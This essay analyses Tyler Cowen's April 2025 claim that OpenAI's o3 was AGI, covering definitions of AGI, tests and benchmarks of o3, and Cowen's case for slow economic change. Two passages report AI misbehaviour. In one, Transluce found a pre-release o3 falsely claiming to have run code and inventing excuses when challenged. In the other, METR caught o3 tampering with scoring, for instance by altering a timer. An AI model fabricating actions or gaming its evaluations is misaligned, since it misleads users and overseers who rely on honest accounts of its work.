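# Tyler Cowen's April 2025 claim that OpenAI's o3 was AGI

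## What Cowen claimed and what he meant by AGI

On 16 April 2025 the American economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the AI model o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released o3 that day. AGI usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, but researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. Many people in the field expect AGI to transform the economy soon after it appears. Cowen claimed that it had already appeared and that society would still change slowly. A reader can accept either claim without the other.

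Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University and directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, according to *Tyler Cowen*, a profile on the Stanford blog The Book Haven. He judged o3 as a heavy user, not as a developer of AI systems. Three months after its release, he told the hosts of TBPN, a live technology talk show, that he used it every day for questions about history, music and travel.

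### What was new in o3

o3 was a reasoning model, which means that it wrote out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it gave an answer. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning. In this method the model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens the patterns behind the attempts that score well. The method itself was a few months old as a commercial product. OpenAI's earlier model o1 had been the first on the market with such training, in late 2024, according to *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

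With o3, OpenAI's reasoning models became able to use and combine every tool in ChatGPT, including web search, Python and image generation, according to *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 both how and when to use these tools. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can search for data from utilities, write code to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain the main factors, and it can search again if the first search turns up too little. OpenAI (2025) explained in the system card, the safety document released with the model, that o3 does all this within its chain of thought. A fact it finds halfway through can therefore change the rest of its reasoning.

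OpenAI reported that outside experts had found 20 per cent fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks. The company called o3 its most powerful reasoning model but did not call it AGI.

### Two rival definitions

OpenAI could have applied its own definition of AGI, which its Charter gives as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company adopted that wording in 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Under this definition, a system must work largely without supervision and beat people at most of what they are paid to do. A model that gives brilliant answers but needs a person to set and check each task would fail the first condition, however well it performed the tasks. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses a much looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans".

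Under the other common definition, which is older, an AGI can do any cognitive task that a human can. In one version, the forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as a human does and just as competently. A commenter on *AGI is Here*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, set a stricter standard by taking "any" literally. On that reading, the test covers whatever a person can do by operating a computer, and a system is not general if it fails at even one task that a typical person can manage. This definition doesn't involve wages or physical labour, so in that respect it is easier to meet than OpenAI's. But it is harder to meet in another respect, because it allows no gaps in ability, while the word "most" in OpenAI's definition allows many.

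### The post of 16 April

Cowen used neither definition in his Marginal Revolution post, *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, which runs to fewer than 150 words, including links. He began, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He then told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" This is the post's only argument for calling o3 AGI. Cowen assumed that readers already had some idea of what AGI would be like, and he invited them to notice that o3 matched it.

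Cowen dismissed benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems used to compare AI systems, with "blah blah blah". OpenAI's announcement had relied on several of them, in programming, mathematics and reading images. Cowen instead joked, "Maybe AGI is like porn — I know it when I see it," and added that he had seen it.

The joke alludes to a 1964 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an Ohio cinema manager who had shown a French film, Louis Malle's *The Lovers*. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but declined to define hard-core pornography. He doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly, and wrote that he knew it when he saw it and that this film was not it. Lawyers have quoted the line ever since, often as an example of a standard that gives nobody else any guidance. Cowen's use of it requires more trust from the reader than Stewart's, because Cowen was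 applying a label while Stewart was withholding one in a doubtful case.

The rest of the post is Cowen's forecast. He thinks AGI, "however you define it", is not much of a social event in itself, and that people will need a long time to learn to use it properly. He saw the users as the limit, not the model. He wrote that he had argued this before, but did not say where. He probably meant his post of 3 February 2025, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, which put in writing much of what he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview at the Progress Conference in 2024.

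He also expected no significant move in securities prices. He thought investors had already priced in rapid progress in AI, and he doubted that they cared about 16 April as a date. The first reason weakens the prediction as a test of his wider view, because if fast progress was already priced in, a quiet week on the stock market would fit either a fast or a slow transformation of the economy.

Despite the words "however you define it", the strength of Cowen's claim that AGI can arrive without much upheaval depends on the definition. If AGI is whatever exceeds a person's earlier expectations, the claim is unsurprising, since impressing people does not by itself reorganise an economy. Under OpenAI's definition, the claim is bold. A system that did most paid work better than people, unsupervised, would be a very large social event unless something kept firms from using it. Cowen did think that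 something would, mainly slow human institutions, but the arrival of o3 does not support this stronger claim, because o3 was not that kind of system. The economist Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI literally bananas*, names Cowen among the smart people who seem to expect AGI without upheaval, and is unsure how much of the disagreement comes down to definitions. A good deal of the disagreement over this one post does come down to definitions.

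### The follow-up

The label drew immediate objections. In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2025) called the argument "half-assed". By 17 April Cowen had published *A note on o3 and AGI* on Marginal Revolution. *AGI, really?* (2025), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes the note under that date and answers it at length.

In the note he stopped insisting on the word, writing, "I don't mind if you don't want to call it AGI." He granted that o3 got some things wrong and that people could trick it, typically with questions that humans find simple. But he still claimed that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board". He supported this with three questions, on a novelist's prose, the market for a painter's work and the local effects of trade policy, and said that even human experts had a tough time doing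 as well on them.

A few lines later, Cowen makes a slightly narrower claim, that o3 far outperforms people "on a vast array of topics and methods". This leaves room for many others on which it does not, so it fits his concession about simple questions, as the broader claim does not. Outsiders can also check it by giving o3 and experts the same questions and comparing their answers. In that respect, Cowen's claim was firmer after he retreated from the word "AGI" than it had been the day before.

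### The March 2024 post

Thirteen months earlier, Cowen had taken what looks like the opposite view of the term. In *Claude 3 Opus and AGI*, a Marginal Revolution post about a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, he wrote that the concept of AGI was not especially well defined. He argued that the model probably could not dribble a basketball "with smarts", in which case its intelligence was not general, and that anyone who replied that this sort of intelligence did not matter was begging the question. He preferred not to centre the argument on the notion of "general", since no intelligence is ever general, except God's, if God exists.

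He also thought the concept played a "counterproductive role" in debate. People who expected AGI to bring doom would be reluctant to admit it had arrived, because no doom was in sight. Sceptics such as Marcus would be reluctant too, because they had spent years disparaging the technology. In his view, commentators' positions on AGI therefore reflected their temperaments more than the models' abilities.

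Cowen then offered a definition after all, which he called a historical one. He said that, "just as a descriptive matter", people who saw Claude 3 Opus five years earlier, in 2019, would have thought it was AGI. He concluded that AGI already existed in this sense.

The post ends with a mock retraction, in which Cowen says that true AGI will never be built and that the people of 2019 were morons whom any program could impress by explaining a joke. "Licensing can continue and Elon is wrong," he added. This appears to refer to a lawsuit that Elon Musk had just brought against OpenAI. Musk argued, among other things, that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside OpenAI's licence to Microsoft. Because money depended on the definition of AGI, the parties had reasons to set the threshold wherever it suited them, and Cowen was making fun of that.

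### What the definition amounts to

Read together, Cowen's 2024 and 2025 posts define AGI as a system at least as capable as someone had earlier expected AGI to be. In 2024 he used what people in general expected in 2019. In 2025 he used what each reader, or he himself, had expected, and gave no date. Neither post sets a level of ability that a system has to reach.

Comparing o3 with what people used to expect has a sensible motive. Critics of AI tend to raise the bar whenever a system clears it, and this comparison would prevent that. One of the hosts of TBPN read Cowen's position this way, as a refusal to move the goalposts. But nobody wrote down most of these earlier expectations. People asked today what they expected in 2019 have to rely on memory, and what they have seen since will colour their answers.

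The verdict therefore also depends on the speaker. Someone who thought of AGI as a machine that could discuss any book would have called o3 AGI within minutes, while someone who had pictured a machine that could run a company would not, even if the two agreed completely on what o3 does. Cowen did not specify how long the visitor in his 2019 test gets to look, and first impressions may not last. A person from 2019 might well have called Claude 3 Opus AGI after an hour, and might have taken it back after a month of use.

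No benchmark can refute Cowen's claim, because it rests on his impression of o3. A failed task would refute a claim of AGI under the strict cognitive definition, and a list of jobs that o3 cannot do would refute one under OpenAI's. In his follow-up, Cowen conceded that o3 makes errors and is easy to trick, but he did not change his judgement. High scores cannot support the claim either, so he was at least consistent in dismissing them. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an AI as Normal Technology essay from the debate that o3 set off, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability has particular significance, and that calling o3 AGI "isn't crazy" but tells us more about AGI than about o3. Cowen would have had few objections to this in March 2024.

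The definition also doesn't explain why 16 April 2025 should be AGI day. Claude 3 Opus, and perhaps an earlier model, had already met the 2019 standard. Cowen evidently saw something new in o3. This was plausibly its ability to search and reason in the same pass, since his three questions depend heavily on gathering scattered facts, but he did not say so in either post. Readers can find what o3 had that Claude 3 Opus lacked in OpenAI's announcement.

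### Later defences of the label

Cowen gave a fuller answer on TBPN on 15 July 2025. He said that everyone has a different definition of AGI, but that o3 clearly met "the definition I grew up with". Under that definition, an AGI can pass a Turing test and does at least as well as expert humans on most intellectual endeavours. (In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.) He repeated that he did not insist on the term and acknowledged that it might be "more misleading than useful".

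This definition is better than the one in the April post because it specifies expert-level performance across most intellectual endeavours, which other people can test. It might even separate o3 from Claude 3 Opus, if the older model fell short of experts in most fields, though Cowen did not make that comparison. His claim that he grew up with this definition is less reliable. The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Cowen was in his mid-thirties, so he presumably grew up with the broader idea of a machine that thinks as well as a person.

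In the same interview he said that AI systems "cannot do most jobs, that's for sure", partly because so many jobs involve the physical world and robots are far away. He also said they still could not dribble a basketball. By his own account of the jobs AI can do, o3 fails OpenAI's definition of AGI. That is also a problem for his claim under the historical standard, because OpenAI's Charter is one of the few written records of what informed people expected of AGI at about the time he chose as his baseline. Cowen could reply that a company's charter is a poor guide to what most people had in mind in 2019. That may be right, but he would then need other evidence of what they did have in mind.

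When the hosts contrasted his view with that of Patel, who thinks that AGI has yet to arrive and will have enormous economic effects, Cowen replied that the two of them used the term in different ways and that the result was confusing. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind on 8 July 2026, Cowen (2026) said that he was not convinced the concept was well defined. He was fully willing to accept that very powerful AI exists, but he thought of it as "a continuum rather than a discrete point". A continuum has no arrival date, so this view is closer to what he wrote about Claude 3 Opus in 2024 than to his post asking whether 16 April was AGI day.

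## What trials and tests of o3 showed

How well o3 did in trials depended heavily on who picked the tasks. Cowen had told readers to try it, and many did within hours of its release. Some gave it work that interested them, while others looked for mistakes. ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, ran it on puzzles that ordinary people can solve and AI models at the time mostly could not.

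### Personal trials

In his Marginal Revolution follow-up, Cowen offered three questions as evidence. He asked why the prose of the Chilean novelist Roberto Bolaño is so electrifying, why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He had borrowed the first question from another user. He judged the answers himself, by his own sense of what experts can do, and mentioned that he had talked to the man at the centre of the Burliuk market. He did not report having anyone else grade o3's answers blind alongside experts' answers to the same questions.

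Only some of o3's answers can be checked for accuracy. Why Bolaño's prose is electrifying is a matter of opinion, and the Knoxville answer is a forecast that Cowen judged before the outcome was known. The Burliuk answer does contain checkable claims, and at least one reader checked them, in a comment on *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, a long review by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. o3 had written that people reportedly used early Burliuk canvases to patch chicken coops at a dacha outside Kyiv, but the page it linked to reported only that tenants at a dacha had let chickens damage the paintings. The error is small, but nobody would notice it without following the link. The same reader thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or even GPT-4, could have done about as well on Bolaño and Burliuk, and that only the Knoxville question, which needed a web search, seemed beyond the older models.

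Mowshowitz found all three answers detailed and well referenced, but fundamentally obvious. He thought anyone with knowledge of the field could have produced them with a workmanlike effort. He attributed part of the disagreement to taste, since Cowen enjoys large amounts of detail while Mowshowitz cares more about the logical structure behind things. He also pointed out that o3 had improved most on earlier models in finding details and putting them together. Cowen had therefore sampled o3 where it was strongest, and his sample cannot support "pretty much across the board". It supports the narrower claim, which Mowshowitz granted, that o3 beats people at producing quick, detailed, referenced briefings.

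Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, tested o3 with a single prompt about a mail-order cheese shop (*On Jagged AGI*, 2025). He asked it to write twenty marketing slogans and choose the best, develop a financial and marketing plan that took account of competitors, design a logo, and build a mock-up website stocking five to ten cheeses. o3 did all of this in less than two minutes. A little over a year earlier, Mollick had asked ChatGPT-4 for the slogans alone. The trial is good evidence of how much o3 would do on vague instructions, but weaker evidence of quality, because Mollick lists what the model produced without checking the financial figures, and no one tried the plan in a real business.

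Mollick also tried o3 on an altered riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, his son reaches hospital, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Mollick's version mentions no father, and the surgeon says that she or he *can* operate, so there is nothing to explain. o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Mollick attributes the error to the training data, which contain the original so many times that o3 answered it instead of the question it was given. Cowen presumably had errors like this in mind when he conceded that simple questions could trick the model. The riddle is not a clean test of the difference between o3 and people, though, because several readers who commented on Mollick's site, One Useful Thing, admitted that they had made the same mistake or had taken "can" for a typing error.

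Mollick concluded that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were credibly a form of "Jagged AGI", meaning that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that a human expert often has to find out where they fail. He wrote that he really didn't know whether they were AGI without the adjective. Marcus overstated Mollick's position when he cited him as an AI enthusiast who had quickly acknowledged that o3 was not really AGI. In the remark Marcus was referring to, Mollick warned that anyone who denies that o3 is AGI because of its gaps may have to wait for a machine that beats every human at every task. When a commenter on Mollick's site said it was a plain fact that o3 fell short of OpenAI's definition, he replied that the matter was obviously up for debate.

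### Searches for errors

Colin Fraser, a long-standing sceptic about language models, tested o3 on addition. He used numbers of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 digits and set ten random sums for every pairing of lengths, 490 in all. o3 got about 87 per cent right. Marcus presented this as a sad sign of how far standards had fallen, since countless ordinary programs would score 100 per cent. He also described the numbers as two-digit, which would have made the result far worse, but Fraser's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives the longer lengths.

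Few people would get through 490 such sums on paper without a mistake. Mowshowitz was puzzled that o3 had not used Python, which would have got every sum right. If Python was available in Fraser's test, as it was to o3 in ChatGPT, the errors reflect poor judgement about when to use a tool more than poor arithmetic.

Transluce, a group that studies the behaviour of AI models, found a more serious problem in a pre-release version of o3, which claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. Its researchers collected over a thousand conversations with the model, some conducted by people and some by AI agents built to probe it. In 71 transcripts, the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and the model gave a number divisible by 3 and claimed to have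 checked it with software. When the user challenged it, the model blamed a clipboard glitch and said the real prime was lost because it had closed the program.

The Transluce researchers suggested that training may encourage this. If a model earns reward only for a correct final answer, a confident guess carries no penalty, and pretending to run code may help it reach the right answer on some problems. The researchers were looking for strange behaviour, so the 71 transcripts don't show how often an ordinary user would meet it. They also found false claims about using a code tool in o1 and o3-mini, so the problem did not begin with o3. But a model that makes up the steps behind its answers, and insists on them when questioned, is hard to use unsupervised, and OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to be highly autonomous.

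The system card reports how often each model answered factual questions correctly and how often it made something up. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 made things up 33 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for o1, but it was also right more often, at 59 per cent against 47. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, o3 made up 51 per cent of its answers and o1 44 per cent, while their accuracy was 49 and 47 per cent. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones.

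The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37 per cent of them without a substantive answer and o3 only 8 per cent. By answering more often, o3 gained 12 points of correct answers and added 17 points of false ones. When o1 gave an answer, it was right about three times in four, while o3 was right slightly less than two times in three. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) cautioned that PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test and that he could find no further details of it. He thought one such number did not justify dozens of headlines. But early users reported the same thing. Mowshowitz quotes one who found o3 "insanely brilliant" about three-quarters of the time and untruthful the rest.

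These errors matter more to Cowen's case than the riddle does. He had conceded that people could trick o3, but a model can invent facts about a person without being tricked. Such errors are failures in factual research, which is the kind of work he praised o3 for.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimated that o3 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. This was better than any other public model and ahead of METR's own projections. But the testers also caught o3 cheating in between 1 and 2 per cent of its attempts. In one exercise, which asked it to make software run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. On one group of research tasks, METR noted, o3's total would have been well above expert level if the testers had missed 7 instances of cheating in 164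 attempts. Such cheating is a fairly good reason to distrust benchmarks, which Cowen had dismissed without giving a reason.

### ARC-AGI-2

Six days after o3's release, ARC Prize published the result that critics have used most against Cowen. According to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 solved 2.9 per cent of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 at medium reasoning effort and 1.9 per cent at low effort. At high effort it usually timed out or returned nothing, and it answered only 15 of 120 tasks, too few to score.

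ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule has turned the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape. Most puzzles in the older ARC-AGI-1 need a single rule. The newer ones combine several, or apply them in sequence so that each step depends on the last, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2*. Solving them requires no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as counting and symmetry. The series goes back to a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, which treated intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Wide reading helps with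 Cowen's questions, but this test is designed so that it doesn't help.

The comparison with people is sound, although the human figure varies. At the launch in March 2025, The Decoder reported that average test takers scored 60 per cent without training and that a panel of ten people solved every task. Chollet and colleagues later put the figure at 66 per cent of individual test grids, or 75 per cent when counted by task. They tested 407 members of the public from many occupations and found no clear link between scores and background in mathematics, programming or puzzles. They also kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, which slightly favours people. This hardly matters beside a score of 3 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent they require to treat a result as a meaningful signal.

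The o3 that Cowen used was also worse at solving puzzles than the preview version publicized in December 2024. The preview scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 88 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. The released model scored 53 per cent at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and with less computing available for each answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on most of the public practice tasks.

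In *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard called the result "conclusive disconfirmation" of Cowen's claim. Bouchard accepted that passing the test would not show that a model was AGI, but held that failing it showed that a model was not. This is right if AGI must do every cognitive task that an ordinary person can do, because one clear gap would then rule a model out. It doesn't follow from Cowen's definition, under which o3 only has to match what people once expected of AGI, because few people in 2019 had coloured-grid puzzles in mind. The result is strong evidence that o3 lacked a general ability that most people have, but whether that disqualifies it as AGI depends on the definition.

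Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, claimed less for it than Bouchard did. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called it a research tool for directing attention to unsolved problems and "not an acid test for AGI". He still judged that even the stronger preview of o3 was not AGI, because it failed some very easy tasks. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard o3 clearly failed, since ARC Prize's test set alone contained 120 such tasks.

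Bouchard also forecast that models two years later would probably be somewhat better "but only somewhat". That soon looked too cautious. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of more than 15,000 entries in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

### The dispute over the label

Marcus had two complaints about Cowen's reasoning that do not depend on any test. The first was that Cowen ignored the existing definitions of AGI, including those of Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, whom Marcus credits with coining the term. Cowen was free to use another definition, but scholars who do so normally say what is wrong with the old ones. The second complaint, which is harder to answer, was that Cowen never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not.

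The most likely explanation is still o3's use of tools, which is mostly what users praised about it. By Mowshowitz's account, the mathematician Daniel Litt tried o3 on advanced problems and found it excellent when the right tool was available and disappointing when it wasn't. Mowshowitz himself thought o3 was far better than its predecessors at getting a job done, but that its underlying intelligence had improved less than it seemed. Tool use does set o3 apart from earlier models, but it is much less clear that it makes o3 AGI, since a person does not become more intelligent when given a search engine.

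Marcus attributes the unevenness to language models doing well when a question is close to their training data and often failing when it differs in small ways. The altered riddle fits this explanation, but o3's 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 fits it less well. The designers made every puzzle in that test unique so that nobody could prepare for it, although o3 had probably had some indirect exposure to the public ones.

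Mowshowitz concluded that o3 was definitely not AGI, "not by 2025 definitions", and wrote that a slim majority of the people who had answered him agreed. In 2024, Cowen's standard had been what people would have said five years earlier, and one of Mowshowitz's respondents thought that showing o3 to people in 2015 would have caused riots. The two verdicts are compatible because o3 could meet the expectations of 2015 but not those of 2025.

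Bill Benzon, who writes New Savanna, was willing to believe that o3's performance was spectacular, even after applying a "fanboy discount" to Cowen's enthusiasm. Like Cowen, he did not much care about the term AGI. But he had long predicted that researchers would understand how language models work before anyone reached AGI. They plainly did not understand them in April 2025, so if o3 was AGI, his prediction was wrong. He decided that o3 had not refuted the spirit of his prediction. His argument concerns whether to call o3 AGI and gives no reason to doubt what it could do. He also noted that o3 could not act in the physical world. Another commenter on Cowen's post had already replied that a robot's skills are a separate problem from knowledge work on a computer.

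### Later definitions and later models

In October 2025 Marcus co-authored a definition of the kind he had accused Cowen of ignoring. He was one of more than thirty authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition excludes physical skills and economic value. To make it measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and assigns 10 points to each, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

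| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

o3 came out between these two models and does not appear in the table. It is hard to see how it could have reached 100 when GPT-5, OpenAI's later model, reached only 57. The separate scores also help to explain why Cowen was so impressed. His questions drew on general knowledge and writing, where GPT-5 has nearly full marks. None of them required the model to remember anything from one week to the next, and there both models score zero.

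The total score is less informative than the profile of individual scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a model can get points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and he doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. With these weights, a model that never learned anything new could still score 90. His objection implies a stricter standard, under which o3 would do worse.

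Four months later, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, took the opposite view. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature* subtitled "The evidence is clear", Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and had discussed the question for a year, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. They begin with Alan Turing's 1950 paper, the source of the Turing test, and argue that current AI would have satisfied him. They also point out that the best systems can do many of the clever things people do and are not confined to one kind of problem.

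This is close to Cowen's position, and better argued, but it concerns the AI of early 2026. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also raises an objection, pointing out that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Many people would grant that o3 had some general intelligence, since it could discuss a novelist and plan a cheese shop without special training for either. But AGI usually means a particular level of general intelligence, and *A Definition of AGI* sets that level high enough to exclude GPT-5. Mollick accepted in April 2025 that AI now passes the Turing test, but added that nobody really knows what this means.

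GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, has done well even on ARC-AGI-3, the test that ARC Prize designed to follow ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in an unfamiliar game-like environment where it must discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one that preserves its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Chollet's standard is that AGI is here when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra is a far better candidate than o3 was.

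GPT-6 Astra's performance helps Cowen's case a little. Bouchard treated o3's failure as a sign that AGI was a long way off, but the newer model's results suggest that weaknesses of this kind did not last long. They do not change what o3 could do in April 2025, and if anything they make it harder to defend calling o3 AGI. Anyone who calls GPT-6 Astra AGI because of such results has to explain why o3 also qualified with 3 per cent on an earlier test. Cowen's historical definition avoids this problem only because it counts both models as AGI.

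## Why Cowen expected slow economic change

Cowen published his growth forecast on 3 February 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI released o3, so it does not depend on whether o3 was AGI. His post made nine numbered points on why take-off, the speed-up in growth that AI might bring, would be fairly slow. In the ninth, he wrote that none of the others came from pessimism about AI models. He expected the models to keep improving but thought the rest of the economy would hold them back.

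### Slow sectors and the cost disease

Cowen's first reason was the cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour. The musicians' pay still has to keep up with wages elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs. Live music becomes more expensive relative to factory goods as a result, and if people keep buying it, a larger share of their spending goes to the sector whose productivity has grown least.

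This slows the whole economy because overall productivity growth is an average of the sectors, weighted by spending. Suppose productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in one sector and 1 per cent in another. If people split their spending evenly, the average is 5.5 per cent. If the fast sector's goods become so cheap that they take only a fifth of spending, the average falls to 2.8 per cent, although neither sector has slowed. Something like this happened with computers. The growth economist Charles Jones (2026) shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk at Stanford, that information technology's share of US output has stayed in the low single digits since the 1980s, because prices fell so fast.

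Cowen expected government, healthcare, education and non-profits to change slowly. In his 2024 interview with Patel, he guessed that these sectors make up half of the US economy, and that organisations which fail to use AI would take some 30 years to disappear. His estimate of half is probably too high because his list counts some spending twice. Public schools are part of both government and education, and many hospitals are non-profits.

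Patel objected that the cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that the cost disease is one case of a more general problem. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes plentiful, the other four limit what the economy can produce. This argument is about bottlenecks rather than wages, and it would hold even if labour were unlimited.

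### Bottlenecks

Cowen's main example was medicine. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients will not get ten times as many drugs until the US Food and Drug Administration approves them faster. He added that many bottlenecks, such as staff who hate AI or a shortage of energy, have nothing to do with regulation. He also mentioned to Patel the example of clean water, which much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks even though the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce.

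A simple calculation shows how strong a bottleneck can be. Suppose that a share s of the work behind every product becomes k times faster, and that each product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Work that took one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours. If the people whose tasks have sped up move over to the slow tasks, total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

When half of the work becomes a hundred times faster, output rises to only 1.98 times its earlier level. Even an infinite speed-up would only double it. If people cannot switch tasks, output does not rise at all, because the slow half produces no more than before.

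But a doubling spread over 30 years would still add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, compared with the half a point Cowen expected. A bottleneck covering half of all work would therefore rule out the decades of 20 per cent growth Patel had asked about, but it would not be enough to explain a forecast as low as Cowen's. His forecast also requires AI to spread slowly, or help only modestly, in the half of the economy that does use it.

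Cowen also told Patel that a drug which might have taken 20 years would arrive in ten, which again leaves the size of the effect unclear. If the number of approvals per year stays the same, the gain is a one-off, with each drug arriving ten years early. If instead the whole economy made 20 years of progress every ten years, growth would double to about 4 per cent.

### The O-ring model

Cowen's third argument, which he called a more extreme form of the second, used the O-ring model. The economist Michael Kremer published the model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Cowen's description, the worst performer sets the level for everyone. A basketball team may be only as good as its weakest defender, since the player he guards can keep taking open shots. Cowen expected humans to be the weakest performers soon. He told readers that they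 were not smart enough to notice directly how much better a future "o5" would be than o3, so most of the extra intelligence would be wasted when it worked with people.

Kremer's own model predicts more benefit from improving only some steps, because it multiplies the quality of all the steps. If a process has ten steps, each done at 0.9 of perfect quality, the result is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. If AI then does nine steps perfectly and a person still does the tenth at 0.9, the result is 0.9, roughly 2.6 times better. By Cowen's description, the result would not improve, because the worst step is still at 0.9.

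Because the steps multiply, firms also gain more from fixing the weak step as the others improve. Raising the tenth step from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.04 when the other nine are at 0.9, but 0.1 when they are at 1. Better AI therefore makes it more profitable to train, help or replace whoever does the weak step, which counts against Cowen's expectation of slow change. He is still right about o3 and o5 in one respect, because once a model does its own steps almost perfectly, a smarter model can improve them only a little.

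He also pointed out that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, and inferred that more intelligence would not raise productivity dramatically. This is weaker evidence, because wage differences between people reflect what a somewhat cleverer employee is worth to a firm. They are a poor guide to what happens when millions of capable workers become available at almost no cost. Patel raised a version of this objection, and Cowen answered that success takes a rare combination of traits, of which IQ is only one.

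### Electricity and the 2 per cent trend

Cowen argued that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years. Factory owners, for example, had to rearrange their plants around electric motors before they gained much from them. He thought AI would spread faster than electricity, but more slowly than people in the industry imagined.

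He then noted that US growth has rarely strayed far from 2 per cent a year for long, even through electrification, cars, antibiotics and the internet. Cowen admitted that he could not explain this satisfactorily, and advised anyone else who couldn't to be wary of forecasts far from 2 per cent. Jones gives the same figure for growth in average income over 150 years, and suggests that growth might have slowed without those inventions and that AI may be merely the next one needed to keep it at 2 per cent.

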